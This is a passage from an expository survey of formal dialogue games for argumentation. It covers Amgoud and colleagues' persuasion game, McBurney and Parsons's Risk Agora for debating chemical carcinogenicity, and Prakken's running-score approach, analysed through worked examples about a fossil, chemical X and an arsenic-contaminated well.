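| 6. Curator asserts not *Cretaceous* | The Geologist can accept this too |
| 7. Geologist accepts not *Cretaceous* | No change |

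By the end, both players are reasoning from the same information, so they have the same acceptable arguments and have to agree. The Curator's private beliefs determined the outcome. A Curator who had never read the notebook could have accepted *Cretaceous* after move 3.

In the example, the Geologist's store ends up containing both *lower* and not *lower*, and both *Cretaceous* and not *Cretaceous*, because the rules never remove anything from it. The logic can handle these contradictions by using the ranking, but someone who read only the store could not tell what the Geologist now thinks.

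Between moves 5 and 6, the Geologist has lost the argument from the label, but *Cretaceous* is still in the Geologist's store. By the definition above, a proposition is an argument for itself, since {*p*} is consistent, entails *p* and contains nothing superfluous. So until the Curator says otherwise at move 6, the Geologist can still use *Cretaceous* as an acceptable argument for itself, which is odd in a game descended from a study of question-begging.

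A similar problem affects the hearer. In the simplest example Prakken gives for the later systems, one player believes *p* and the other believes nothing, and merely asserting *p* is enough to make the other player accept it. Amgoud and colleagues assume in their discussion that a hearer can't accept a claim before seeing the support for it, but their definitions don't ensure this. Leaving a player's unsupported claims out of the other player's reasoning could fix the problem.

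The ranking of a derived claim also matters, and Prakken finds the later rules unclear on it. If *Cretaceous* had gone into layer 2 along with its premises, the Curator could have accepted it immediately without mentioning the notebook.

### What the theorems establish

Two of the four theorems in the 2000 paper concern arguments and don't mention dialogue between players. One shows that the set of acceptable arguments defends each of its members, even under a stricter definition in which the defender must defeat the attacker and the attacker can't successfully attack it in return. The other shows that an argument passes the defender-and-attacker test if and only if it is acceptable, so a player can rely on the test.

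A third theorem extends this to dialogues. Its main part is that every argument the players can produce is acceptable to at least one of them, which follows fairly directly from the condition on asserting. Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons add that players can still lie if they can construct an acceptable argument for the lie.

The theorem also states that an argument acceptable to one player is acceptable to the other. As printed, it gives both players the same private beliefs, apparently by mistake, which makes the claim trivially true. If each player has their own beliefs, the claim can't hold throughout a dialogue. At move 3, for example, the Geologist's argument from the label was acceptable to the Geologist but not to the Curator. The claim holds once the players have disclosed everything relevant, but the rules don't require them to do that.

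The remaining theorem states that the moves are sufficient to model three of Walton and Krabbe's types of dialogue. The authors distinguish these by which acceptable arguments each player has at the start:

| Type | Player P | Player C |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Has an acceptable argument for *p* | Has an acceptable argument for not-*p* |
| Inquiry | Has none for *p* | Has none for *p* |
| Information-seeking | Has none for *p* | Has one for *p* |

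In an inquiry, the players try to find out whether their combined beliefs provide an acceptable argument for *p*. In information-seeking, P opens with a question, C answers, and they may then argue about the answer. The case for the theorem is a description of how the same moves serve each purpose. It doesn't show that players in an inquiry will find the argument they are looking for, and in some later versions they can miss one that is available. Negotiation and deliberation need more than these moves, because players have to argue about what they intend to do as well as what they believe.

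A player can't use the table to choose a type of dialogue, because it refers to the other player's private beliefs. Cogan, Parsons and McBurney (2005), in *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?*, therefore restated the conditions in terms of what the player who starts the dialogue believes about the other. It makes sense to try to persuade someone of *p* if you believe *p*, you think they don't, and you want them to. The other person need not want to resolve anything. For example, an evangelist may try to persuade a householder who has no interest in discussing religion. A lost traveller can sensibly ask a stranger for directions without knowing whether the stranger can help.

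This approach also revealed a type of dialogue missing from Walton and Krabbe's list. In this type, which Cogan and colleagues call verification, a player who already believes *p* wants to check whether someone else does too. Scientists do this when they ask a colleague to confirm a reading they are fairly sure of.

### Confident, careful and thoughtful players

The 2000 rule sets the same standard for every player. It prevents a player from proposing a conjecture that faces an unanswered objection, although scientists often propose such conjectures and look for the answer later. In *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* (2002), Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud let the standard vary between players, and they added another level in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (2003).

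| Standard | A player who asserts by it is | A player who accepts by it is |
|---|---|---|
| Has any argument for *p* | confident | credulous |
| Has an argument for *p*, and no stronger argument for not-*p* | careful | cautious |
| Has an acceptable argument for *p* | thoughtful | sceptical |

The 2000 system corresponds to a player who is thoughtful and sceptical.

The four facts about the fossil show that a careful player and a thoughtful player with the same information may assert opposite things, so a thoughtful player is not just a stricter version of a careful one. A careful player compares the arguments for and against *Cretaceous*. The label and the map support it at level 2, and only the visitor's guess opposes it, at level 3, so the careful player can assert *Cretaceous*. A thoughtful player also checks the premises, finds that the notebook contradicts the label, and can assert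 only that the fossil is not Cretaceous. A confident player can assert either.

Parsons and colleagues define misleading as getting another player to accept something that the speaker would not accept. This can happen whenever a player's standard for asserting is met by something that fails their standard for accepting. A player who is confident and sceptical can mislead, and so can one who is careful and sceptical, because of cases like the fossil. A credulous player can never mislead, because they would accept anything they can assert.

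Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons show that some pairings avoid the problem. If both players are careful and cautious, one can convince the other of *p* only by believing it more strongly than either of them believes not-*p*. If both are thoughtful and sceptical, one can convince the other only if *p* is acceptable to both when the dialogue ends. Neither result guarantees that *p* is true, since both players may lack the fact that would change their minds.

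It isn't obvious that science should avoid misleading players. A confident author and a sceptical referee seem like a reasonable division of labour, and the same scientist may play both roles in one week. Parsons and colleagues defend the combination on practical grounds. Checking every possible objection takes time, so a player may do better to assert something that seems reasonable and look for further support only if somebody objects.

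The time needed can be enormous, since a player with 20 beliefs has more than a million possible sets of premises to consider. The authors proved that deciding whether any argument exists for a given claim is harder, in the worst case, than the problems computer scientists usually call intractable (assuming, as most of them do, that these classes of problem differ). Even with instant answers to every problem in the class NP, such as whether a set of formulas is consistent, the task would still be as hard as the hardest problems in that class. Checking that an argument is acceptable is harder still, because the player also has to look for attackers and then for defences against them.

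### Making the dialogue end

Under the 2000 rules, two players could keep accepting propositions forever, or challenge the same one again and again. Amgoud and colleagues knew this, but assumed that players would stick to the subject, have a reason for talking and recognise when to stop. They expected some outside institution to enforce this behaviour. Later work by Parsons and others built more of these requirements into the protocol.

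Their persuasion protocol works as follows:

1. A asserts *p*.
2. B accepts *p* if B's standard allows. If not, B asserts not-*p* if that is allowed, and otherwise challenges *p*.
3. If B asserted not-*p*, the players swap roles and go through the same steps for not-*p*.
4. If B challenged *p*, A asserts the premises that support it, and B responds to each one as in step 2.
5. B accepts *p*, or the dialogue ends.

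In the 2003 version, the dialogue also ends as soon as a player repeats a move. This guarantees termination, because players have finitely many beliefs and so can make only finitely many different moves. That argument alone would allow dialogues of exponential length, but the actual limit is much lower. A player who has to defend a premise can usually offer only the premise itself, and challenging it again would be a repetition. The number of moves therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of beliefs of whichever player has more. Similar limits have been proved for inquiry and information-seeking dialogues.

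In *The mechanics of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge later analysed these protocols and found that they all share the same core steps: an assertion, a challenge, the supporting premises, and then acceptance or rejection. This gave them a better limit on the length of information-seeking dialogues, which depends only on how many premises the answer rests on, not on how much else the players believe.

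Guaranteeing that a dialogue ends can keep players from using their evidence. Prakken gives an example in symbols that also fits the fossil. Suppose the Curator has never seen the notebook and has only the visitor's guess. The Geologist's label and map would change the Curator's mind. The Geologist asserts *Cretaceous*. The Curator can't accept it and has an acceptable argument against it, so the Curator must assert not *Cretaceous*. The Geologist can't accept that and may not repeat *Cretaceous*, so the Geologist challenges it. The Curator offers the guess as its own support. The Geologist could only repeat the challenge, so the dialogue ends without the label or map coming up.

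Parsons and colleagues admit that stopping here seems unnatural, and they suggest letting players argue about the grounds for a counterargument or return to earlier points. The 2000 rules already allow this, since players can keep exchanging reasons after a counterclaim, but they also allow players to babble.

### One ranking for both players

In both the original system and these later versions, the two players must agree on how trustworthy every fact is, and their ranking never changes. The Geologist gave in at move 5 because both players ranked the notebook above the label. If the Geologist had thought the collector careless, the notebook would not have settled the dispute, and the players would have had no move for arguing about the ranking.

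Parsons and colleagues illustrate the limitation with a dispute about whether Henry Kissinger was a bad man. The system can represent B's change of mind if B learns from A that Kissinger helped to prolong the Vietnam War, and this outweighs B's reasons for thinking well of him. But it can't represent the change if B knew this all along, thought Kissinger's record as a statesman mattered more, and later weighed the two differently. The late stages of the dispute over the steady-state theory involved a disagreement of this kind.

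The logic is deductive, as in Walton and Krabbe's games, and again doesn't allow an inference attack. The Critic in the drug trial could deny "if *fell*, then *lowers*" only by asserting that the drug doesn't lower blood pressure.

The games also have only two players, whereas a scientific claim may have dozens of critics with different evidence. Amgoud and colleagues suggested that the "agoras" McBurney and Parsons were then developing might allow more players. In 2001, Amgoud and Parsons published a separate system for players whose rankings of trustworthiness conflict.

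## How does a game built for scientific claims run from assertion to verdict?

McBurney and Parsons presented the Risk Agora in 2000 as a dialogue game for debating whether a chemical causes cancer in people. Any number of people can take part. They can dispute whether the evidence is true and, unlike players in the games of Amgoud and colleagues, whether it supports a claim. The Agora keeps a verdict on each claim and updates it after every move.

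Evidence about whether a chemical causes cancer often conflicts. Researchers may compare its structure with that of a known carcinogen, test it on cells in a dish or on rats, study people whose jobs expose them to it, or work out what it does inside the body. The US Environmental Protection Agency has guidelines for combining such results. McBurney and Parsons, in *Dialectical Argumentation for Reasoning about Chemical Carcinogenicity*, compare these guidelines to an algorithm for weighing evidence dispassionately, as if only one person were in the debate. They wanted to represent a debate among several people, who may disagree even about which inferences are acceptable.

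### Principles and borrowings

McBurney and Parsons designed the Agora around two norms they credit for part of science's success: anyone may contest a proposed explanation, and every accepted explanation can later be overturned. They also borrowed from several philosophers.

McBurney and Parsons took the idea of making nature a party to the debate from Pera, and their model of an argument from Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In Toulmin's model, data support a claim through a warrant, a general statement connecting the two, and a modality such as "probably" indicates how strong the support is. *Ensemble Theory* (McBurney and Parsons, 2002) gives the example of a patient with a family history of breast cancer. The history is the data, the claim is that the patient has a high chance of developing the disease, and the warrant connects anyone's chances of developing it to their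 family history.

The rules of conduct go back to Jürgen Habermas, who asked how people could settle moral questions through discussion that every reasonable participant would consider fair. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy turned Habermas's ideas into a list of rules, which McBurney and Parsons adapted into ten requirements for the Agora. For example, anyone may take part, anyone who asserts a claim must give an argument for it if asked, and nobody may contradict themselves. McBurney and Parsons left out Alexy's rules on relevance, because each debate concerns a single chemical, and added a requirement that people can qualify a claim when others challenge it.

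One of the ten requirements deals with the critic who keeps asking "why?". A participant who has given an argument doesn't have to defend it further until somebody offers a counterargument.

McBurney and Parsons also agree with Paul Feyerabend that standards for assessing theories vary with field, context and period. The Agora therefore has no rule about how strongly a participant should believe a conclusion, given the evidence. Participants state how strongly they believe it, and others may object.

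### Making and contesting a claim

An argument in the Agora is a chain of inferences. Formally, an argument for a claim θ is a triple (G, R, θ), where G contains the premises and intermediate conclusions, and R contains the inference rules ⊢₁, ⊢₂, …, ⊢ₙ that connect them:

Θ₀ ⊢₁ θ₁

θ₁, Θ₁ ⊢₂ θ₂

…

θₙ₋₁, Θₙ₋₁ ⊢ₙ θ

Each line starts from the previous conclusion, adds any new premises, and applies one rule. The rules need not be deductive, and participants can introduce new ones during the debate.

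Participants label every premise, conclusion and rule. McBurney and Parsons use a scale that Paul Krause and colleagues devised for risk assessment, which runs from strongest to weakest through Certain, Confirmed, Probable, Plausible, Supported and Open. Inference rules have a separate scale, which can be as simple as Valid and Invalid. A participant may call a conclusion Confirmed while calling one of its premises only Plausible. Amgoud and colleagues, by contrast, treat an argument as never stronger than its weakest premise.

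| Group | Move | Meaning or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Propose *p* | The speaker has an argument for *p* |
| Claim | Assert *p* | The speaker has an argument for *p* and finds it compelling |
| Give reasons | Query a claim | Whoever made the claim must show their argument at once |
| Give reasons | Show an argument | Presents the whole chain, with its labels |
| Contest | Contest a claim, premise, inference rule, label or consequence | The speaker disagrees with that part |
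| Resolve | Accept a claim | The speaker adopts the claim and the argument for it |
| Resolve | Qualify an argument | Adds premises at the start of the chain |
| Resolve | Change labels | Revises how strongly the speaker holds each part |
| Resolve | Retract a claim | Removes it from the speaker's store |

Participants can also ask whether anyone has an argument for a claim, and can argue forward from a claim to its consequences. For example, someone who claims that a solvent causes cancer may not have considered what follows from that. A critic can point out that workers who handle the solvent should have higher rates of cancer than other people, which somebody could check.

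A claim goes into the speaker's commitment store whether it is proposed or asserted, and the speaker must defend it on request. But the ban on self-contradiction covers only assertions, so a participant can propose both *p* and not-*p* while thinking the matter through. In *Chance Discovery Using Dialectical Argumentation*, McBurney and Parsons describe a successor, the Discovery Agora, in which a proposal no longer goes into the speaker's store.

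Contesting a claim can commit the critic to more than a challenge does in Hamblin's tradition. If someone queries the objection, the critic must either give the claim a different label or claim its negation with a stronger label than the original speaker used.

Accepting a claim in the Agora is also a bigger commitment than conceding one in Walton and Krabbe's games. It counts as proposing the claim and presenting the argument for it as one's own, so the person who accepts it can't leave its defence to somebody else. The Agora has no move for granting a premise just for the sake of argument.

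Qualifying was supposed to let a participant narrow a claim instead of abandoning it. However, it only adds a premise to the argument and leaves the conclusion unchanged. The new premise can't be one the argument already uses, or the claim itself, which would beg the question. A participant whose argument works only at high doses can add the dose as a premise, but must make a new claim to say "the chemical causes cancer at high doses".

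Participants in the Agora don't take turns, and the game has no winner and no stopping rule. McBurney and Parsons expected people to use it to represent a debate that had already happened or was still going on elsewhere, not to conduct one live.

### From rats to people

The freedom to contest inference rules matters a good deal for carcinogens, because many steps separate a test on animals from a claim about people. In a typical test, researchers repeatedly give groups of animals a chemical at two or three doses and give a control group none. They count the cancers in each group until the end of the animals' natural lifespan, kill the survivors, and check whether the chemical made a statistically significant difference. McBurney and Parsons list twelve inferences between this result and a claim about people at a specified dose.

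One step is the inference from animals to people. Formaldehyde caused significant nasal cancers in rats but not in mice, so a researcher needs some reason to think that people resemble one species more than the other. When McBurney and Parsons were writing, studies of people whose jobs exposed them to high levels had found no significant increase in such cancers. In 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified formaldehyde as carcinogenic to humans, partly because of newer studies of workers.

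Another is the step from large doses to small ones. At normal levels of exposure, most cancers affect no more than a few percent of the population, so an experiment with realistic doses would need an enormous number of animals to detect an increase. Researchers give the animals much larger doses and use a mathematical model to estimate the effect of smaller ones. Two models for aflatoxin, a mould toxin found in peanuts, both had theoretical support, but their estimates of the risk to people differed by a factor of 40,000.

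Large doses also complicate the relationship between the dose researchers administer and the dose that reaches the target organ. Tissue in the nose blocks some of a chemical at first, but a large enough dose can destroy this defence. Ten times the dose may therefore deliver more than ten times as much of the chemical to the rest of the body.

Unlike the other eleven steps, the step from a sample of animals to the whole population of that species has a statistical theory. If researchers choose the sample at random, they can calculate how often the inference will go wrong. McBurney and Parsons hoped that somebody would eventually find similar limits for the other steps and combine them into a limit on the error in the whole argument. That seems optimistic, because nobody has a random sample of chemicals with known effects in both rats and people. The chemicals people have studied most are the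 ones they already suspected of being harmful.

In the Agora, a critic can accept that rats got cancer and directly challenge the inference from rats to people, whereas Rescher's opponent could only add an exception.

### Nature's commitment store

Nature has a commitment store in the Agora, like the participants, but the community fills it in. McBurney and Parsons considered several ways to do this. A sceptical community could give each claim the weakest label that any of its supporters gave it, a credulous community could use the strongest, and others could vote. They chose instead to base nature's labels on which arguments people have given:

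| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has given an argument for the claim |
| Supported | Somebody has given an argument for it |
| Plausible | Somebody has given a consistent argument for it |
| Probable | Somebody has given a consistent argument for it, and nobody has given a rebuttal |
| Confirmed | Somebody has given a consistent argument for it, and nobody has given a rebuttal or a premise attack |
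| Certain | The claim is a logical tautology, such as "*p* or not-*p*" |

A claim gets the strongest label whose condition it meets. An argument is consistent if none of its premises implies the negation of another.

"Probable" is a strange name for the fourth condition, because a claim can meet it even when its only argument has a refuted premise, as long as nobody has argued for the opposite claim. In the drug trial, "the drug lowers blood pressure" would still be Probable after the Critic showed that a clerk had swapped the groups' labels.

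The number of arguments on each side doesn't affect the verdict. McBurney and Parsons describe a larger debate with four arguments that a chemical X causes cancer and three that it doesn't. One argument for the claim is that people and rats both produce X naturally but mice do not, which might explain why X gave cancer to rats and not to mice. One argument against it is that the human body gets rid of excess X. After considering how the arguments attack one another, McBurney and Parsons count four remaining in favour of the claim and one against. They leave the question of which side is stronger to people's degrees of belief. Under the conditions in the table, both the claim and its negation would be Plausible.

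The quality of a rebuttal makes no difference either. An argument must be consistent to make its own conclusion Plausible, but it can rebut another argument without being consistent. Anyone can therefore lower a Confirmed claim to Plausible with a bad argument for its negation.

A more serious problem is that players can contest the inference rule behind any of the twelve steps, but doing so has no effect on nature's labels. The conditions for the labels mention only rebuttals and premise attacks, and inference rules are not premises. If every toxicologist in the Agora rejected the step from rats to people, but nobody argued that X was safe, "X causes cancer in people" would remain Confirmed.

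Nature also has no move for reporting the result of an experiment. Results enter the debate only when a participant uses them as premises. The Discovery Agora has a stage for discussing what to test. Participants can then run the test outside the dialogue and report back. In McBurney and Parsons's example about flooding on the Clarence River in Australia, participants on two tributaries report rain, and one at the river's mouth suggests finding out whether a high tide is due.

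### A debate about chemical X

McBurney and Parsons illustrate the Risk Agora with a short invented debate among four participants. Five propositions come up:

- *carcinogen*: X causes cancer in people.
- *rat tests*: in experiments, X caused significant cancers in rats.
- *in people*: the human body produces X naturally.
- *in rats*: rats produce X naturally.
- *natural is safe*: a chemical that the body produces naturally does not cause cancer.

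The last two columns show nature's labels after each move.

| Move | *carcinogen* | not *carcinogen* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Open | Open |
| 1. Participant 1 asserts *carcinogen*, with the label Confirmed | Open | Open |
| 2. Participant 2 queries this | Open | Open |
| 3. Participant 1 argues from *rat tests*, using the rule that what causes cancer in an animal species causes it in people | Confirmed | Open |
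| 4. Participant 2 contests *carcinogen* | Confirmed | Open |
| 5. Participant 3 queries the objection | Confirmed | Open |
| 6. Participant 2 proposes not *carcinogen*, with the label Plausible | Confirmed | Open |
| 7. Participant 1 queries this | Confirmed | Open |
| 8. Participant 2 argues from *in people* and *natural is safe* | Plausible | Plausible |
| 9. Participant 4 contests *natural is safe* | Plausible | Plausible |
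| 10. Participant 4 argues from *in rats* and *rat tests* that *natural is safe* is false | Plausible | Plausible |

At move 3, a single argument from tests on one species is enough for "Confirmed", because nobody has replied yet. But regulators are more careful: according to McBurney and Parsons, the Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines allow strong animal evidence alone to establish that a chemical is a "probable" human carcinogen, and most cautious scientists would claim no more than that. *Rat tests*, on which the whole argument depends, is still Open in nature's store because nobody has given an argument for it.

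Move 6 does not follow the rule for replying to a query about an objection. Participant 1 had called *carcinogen* Confirmed, so Participant 2 could reply with its negation only by using a stronger label, and the only one is Certain. Participants can propose anything at any time, so the move is legal as a new proposal, but it leaves Participant 3's query unanswered. Dropping the requirement for a stronger label would be better, because a critic with a fairly good counterargument should be able to give it without pretending to be certain.

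Move 10 removes the support for the only argument against *carcinogen*, but the label stays at Plausible because Confirmed requires that nobody has given a rebuttal, and Participant 2 gave one at move 8. Read literally, the condition would still fail if Participant 2 retracted the argument, because somebody would still have given it. Once anyone rebuts a claim, it can never be Confirmed afterwards, which is odd in a game built on the principle that everything is defeasible.

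The example tracks only *carcinogen* and its negation, but the same conditions apply to every claim. After move 10, "*natural is safe* is false" is Confirmed, because nobody has attacked the argument for it. The claim *not carcinogen*, whose only argument relies on *natural is safe*, has the same label as *carcinogen*.

### Does the last argument work?

For move 10, McBurney and Parsons cite a rule called And Introduction, which lets someone who has *p* and *q* infer "*p* and *q*". Applied to *in rats* and *rat tests*, the rule yields only "rats produce X naturally, and X caused cancers in rats", not the conclusion that *natural is safe* is false.

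If *natural is safe* is a generalisation about all chemicals and all species, X in rats is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes it. That step is valid, but it relies on a further rule that the participants haven't stated. It also needs a logic that can express "every chemical" and "every species". The Agora's propositional language can't express these because it treats each statement as a single unit.

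A propositional version of *natural is safe* would have to be a conditional about X in people. At move 8, Participant 2 used modus ponens, the rule that leads from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" to *q*. To get from *in people* to not *carcinogen*, Participant 2 needs "if the human body produces X naturally, then X does not cause cancer in people". To refute that conditional, Participant 4 would have to show that the human body produces X naturally and that X causes cancer in people. The second of these is the claim under dispute, and tests on rats could establish it only with the rule from animals to people that Participant 1 relied on.

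So the argument works against the broad generalisation once someone adds the missing step, but it doesn't work against the narrow conditional. Participant 2 could reasonably retreat to the conditional and say that the claim was never about rats.

In the larger debate, McBurney and Parsons use a more careful generalisation, that a chemical the body produces is rarely carcinogenic at normal bodily levels. One experiment on rats can't refute this, because "rarely" allows for exceptions and researchers usually give rats far more than the normal level. Formaldehyde fits the generalisation well, because the human body produces small amounts and the cancer concern is about people who breathe in much more.

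None of this affects nature's labels. Participant 4 called the inference Valid, and the Agora does not check whether a conclusion follows by the rule a participant cites. Another participant could contest the inference, but this would not change the verdict, as with the step from rats to people.

### The 2001 revision

McBurney and Parsons changed the labels in 2001 in a longer paper on representing uncertainty. They summarise the new list as Accepted, Probable, Plausible, Supported and Open. The three weakest labels keep their old conditions. Probable now requires a consistent argument that nobody has attacked, which used to be the condition for Confirmed. The drug with the swapped labels would therefore drop to Plausible. A claim is Accepted if somebody has given a consistent argument for it and every argument attacking that argument has been attacked.

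McBurney and Parsons, in *Formalizing Scenario Analysis*, call such a claim "well-defended". An objection no longer counts permanently against a claim, because somebody can answer it. The debate about X now ends differently:

| After move | *carcinogen* | not *carcinogen* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Probable or Accepted | Open |
| 8 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 10 | Accepted | Plausible |

After move 10, the only attack on the argument for *carcinogen* is Participant 2's, and Participant 4 has attacked that. Not *carcinogen* fails the test because nobody has attacked Participant 4's argument. The final verdict therefore goes to *carcinogen*, as it should, because the opposing side has lost a premise.

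The entry for move 3 depends on how one reads the definition. No argument has attacked Participant 1's, so it is trivially true that every attacking argument has been attacked, and *carcinogen* is Accepted. On that reading, every Probable claim is also Accepted, and Probable has no use as a separate label. But McBurney and Parsons describe a claim that is Probable at first, then only Plausible, and later Accepted, which suggests they wanted to reserve Accepted for claims that have survived at least one attack. This makes some sense because an untested claim deserves less trust than one that people have tried and failed to defeat. But it would also give a claim's supporters a reason to arrange a weak objection that they could answer.

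The entry for move 8 is a problem. Participant 1's and Participant 2's arguments rebut each other, so each has an attacker that is itself under attack. By the definition as summarised, the community therefore accepts both that X causes cancer in people and that it doesn't.

Requiring the answer to an attack to come from an argument other than the one attacked would stop an argument from defending itself merely by contradicting its rival. This would fix the debate about X, but not the larger debate with four arguments on one side and three on the other. There, each side could use one of its arguments to defend another, and both conclusions would again be Accepted.

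The definition also doesn't test whether the answer to an attack is any good. Suppose someone shows at move 11 that rats don't produce X and that the laboratory had contaminated its samples. This attacks a premise of Participant 4's argument, which was the only objection to *natural is safe*. Yet Participant 2's argument still counts as attacked, so *carcinogen* stays Accepted. The negation of *carcinogen* becomes Accepted too, because both arguments against it are now under attack.

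The method of rounds that Amgoud and colleagues adapted from Dung handles all of this better, even without their ranking of premises. After move 8, it admits neither side's argument, since each depends on itself for its defence. After move 10, it admits Participant 4's argument in the first round, because nobody has attacked it, and Participant 1's in the second. After move 11, it drops both arguments, and the dispute about X is undecided again.

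### Why the completeness theorem is easy to prove

McBurney and Parsons prove two theorems about the original Agora. The first is that its rules meet the ten requirements adapted from Alexy, and the proof matches each requirement to the rules that satisfy it. The match isn't perfect. For example, one requirement is that nobody may contradict themselves, but the rule cited for it covers only assertions.

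The second theorem is that the Agora is "consistent and complete", which sounds like a much stronger result. It uses two definitions:

- The *natural valuation* of a claim is 1 if nature's label for it is Confirmed, and otherwise 0. A value of 1 means "currently accepted as true".
- A *provisional proof* of a claim is a consistent argument for it that has no rebuttals or premise attacks.

Consistency here means that every claim with a provisional proof has the value 1, and completeness means the converse. But a claim is Confirmed when somebody has given a consistent argument for it and nobody has given a rebuttal or a premise attack. This is almost the definition of a provisional proof, except that a provisional proof depends on which arguments exist, while the label depends on which ones people have given. The theorem removes this difference by assuming that participants eventually give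 every argument that exists.

In ordinary logic, a completeness theorem connects truth and proof, which are defined separately. A formula's truth depends on what its symbols mean, while a proof is a sequence of steps that follow rules, and it takes real work to show that every formula true under all interpretations has a proof. McBurney and Parsons's definitions lack this separation, because the natural valuation stands in for the scientific community's opinion. The two acknowledge this, and argue that science has no privileged access to any truth beyond that opinion. Their theorem therefore shows that two descriptions of the same verdict agree, but gives no reason to think that the chemicals the Agora labels as carcinogens really cause cancer.

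The descriptions don't quite agree. A tautology is labelled Certain, not Confirmed, so its natural valuation is 0 even if it has a provisional proof. Giving the value 1 to claims labelled either Certain or Confirmed would fix this.

The assumption that participants eventually give every argument is harder to repair. McBurney and Parsons let participants introduce any inference rule, valid or not. Somebody could introduce the rule "from any statement, infer that X is safe", and a similar rule would provide an argument for or against any other claim. If these all count as arguments and participants eventually give them all, every claim has a rebuttal and none is ever Confirmed. The theorem would still hold, but only because no claim would have a provisional proof. To avoid this, the assumption would have to cover only arguments that a reasonable participant might offer, and the Agora has no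 rule for identifying them.

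## When is a defeasible claim settled, and can the verdict change?

The games described so far settle a claim in four ways. In Rescher's game, a judge, called the determiner, gives a ruling. In pure persuasion, one player gives in. In the game of Amgoud and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether the claim has an acceptable argument. In the Risk Agora, the claim gets a label that depends on which arguments people have made. These tests can give different verdicts even in a short dispute.

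### One well, four tests

Suppose a Chemist claims that a village well contains a dangerous amount of arsenic, because a laboratory found arsenic in a bottle of water. The dispute goes like this:

1. The Chemist argues that the well is contaminated, since the bottle came from this well.
2. A Critic argues that the bottle came from somewhere else, since the technician mixed up the bottles.
3. The Chemist argues that the technician did not mix them up, since the technician wrote down each bottle's number while standing at the well.
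4. The Critic concedes that the well is contaminated.
5. A villager argues that the technician wrote nothing down at the well, since the log file dates from the next evening.

All the arguments are equally strong, and each one after the first attacks a premise of an earlier one. The judge is a water inspector who never declares a well contaminated based on a single bottle. The last column uses the Agora's 2001 labels.

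| After step | Inspector's ruling | Has the Critic conceded? | Is there an acceptable argument? | Agora label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not established | No | Yes | Probable or Accepted |
| 2 | Not established | No | No | Plausible |
| 3 | Not established | No | Yes | Accepted |
| 4 | Not established | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| 5 | Not established | Yes | No | Accepted |

By the end, the concession and the label favour the Chemist, and the other two tests go against the claim.

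The label is wrong here for the same reason as in the debate about chemical X. The Critic's objection still counts as answered even though the villager has defeated the answer. The method of rounds admits the villager's argument and then the Critic's, but never the Chemist's.

The concession shows what the Critic will no longer dispute, which depends on how easily the Critic gives in. Parsons and colleagues proved that in their information-seeking dialogues, a credulous player always ends up accepting the answer to their question if the other player has an argument for it. Still, a concession gives people a point to stop. The verdict on whether an acceptable argument exists changes three times in five steps.

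The inspector can consider things nobody has argued, such as the risk of relying on one bottle. That seems sensible, but another inspector might have ruled the other way, and the transcript wouldn't show which was right.

"Acceptable" also has more than one definition. Fan and Toni (2014), in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, combine everything two players disclose and check the claim against the result, using any of three definitions. Suppose two theories have one argument each, and the arguments attack each other. On the most lenient definition, a set of arguments is acceptable if it doesn't attack itself and it attacks everything that attacks it, so each theory passes on its own. Under the method of rounds neither passes, because each argument's only defence against the other is itself. Readers therefore need to know which definition was used when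 a theory is said to have an acceptable argument.

### Facts or tactics?

We can judge whether an argument is acceptable from what the players have said or from everything they know. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) show in *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* that this choice can change the verdict. Any argument that can be built from the players' public commitment stores can also be built from all their beliefs together. But an argument that is acceptable given the commitment stores may not be acceptable given everything the players know, because the undisclosed facts may include an objection. If the villager keeps quiet about the log file, the Chemist's argument is acceptable given what the players have said, but not given what they know.

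Parsons and colleagues describe two attitudes to whether tactics should affect the result of a dialogue. A player might like them to, since that gives the player some control. A designer of the rules would prefer players with the same knowledge to reach the same result however they play, so that nobody can mislead anybody else. For science the designer's attitude seems clearly better, because whether a well is safe to drink from shouldn't depend on who spoke first.

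A designer can pursue this by making sure that the winner is the player whom the exchanged arguments support or, more ambitiously, by making sure that the players exchange every argument that matters.

### Prakken's running score

Prakken's *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (2005) takes the first approach. If a dispute ends only when somebody gives in, a player can avoid losing by holding out until the other gets tired. Players also rarely run out of things to say, because they can look something up or make a new observation. Prakken therefore defines who is winning at every point in the dialogue.

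Each move after the first must reply to one earlier move by the other player, either by attacking it or by surrendering to it.

| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim *p* | Challenge *p* | Concede *p* |
| Challenge *p* | Argue for *p* | Retract *p* |
| Argue *p* since S | Challenge a premise, or give a counterargument that defeats the argument | Concede a premise, or concede *p* |

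Every move is either "in" or "out", except a surrender, which nobody can attack. A move is in if the other player has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out, so a move with no replies is in. Surrendering to an argument means conceding its conclusion. A player who concedes one premise can still attack another. The proponent is currently winning if the opening move is in, and otherwise the opponent is.

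Suppose the Critic had found the log file and used it instead of conceding. The Critic's last argument would be in, because it has no replies. The Chemist's argument about the bottle numbers would be out, the Critic's argument about the mix-up would be in, and the Chemist's opening argument would be out. The Critic would be winning, the same result as the method of rounds gives. But if the Critic concedes at step 4, the opening move is in for good, even if the log file is found later.

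Some earlier designers determined the current winner by applying a separate logical procedure to the undisputed premises. Prakken proved that the score can replace this procedure. The proponent is winning if and only if the dialogue contains an argument for the claim that is acceptable given the premises that nobody has retracted or left undefended against a challenge. The theorem applies to finite dialogues without surrenders in which the players have made every counterargument that their combined premises allow.

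That last condition is easy to miss. Suppose the bottle with arsenic was number 7, and the Chemist mentioned in the opening argument that this well was the technician's third stop. To show that nobody mixed up the bottles, the Chemist then argues that the technician filled one bottle at each stop, in order, starting with number 1. The Critic could combine these statements to argue that this well's bottle was number 3. If the Critic doesn't notice, the Chemist is winning, even though the Chemist's own premises no longer support the claim.

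Some protocols would stop the Critic from using this point even after noticing it. If players may reply only once to each move, the Critic can't attack the opening argument again, having already answered it with the mix-up. Prakken regards such protocols as potentially unfair for this reason.

### What relevance rules add

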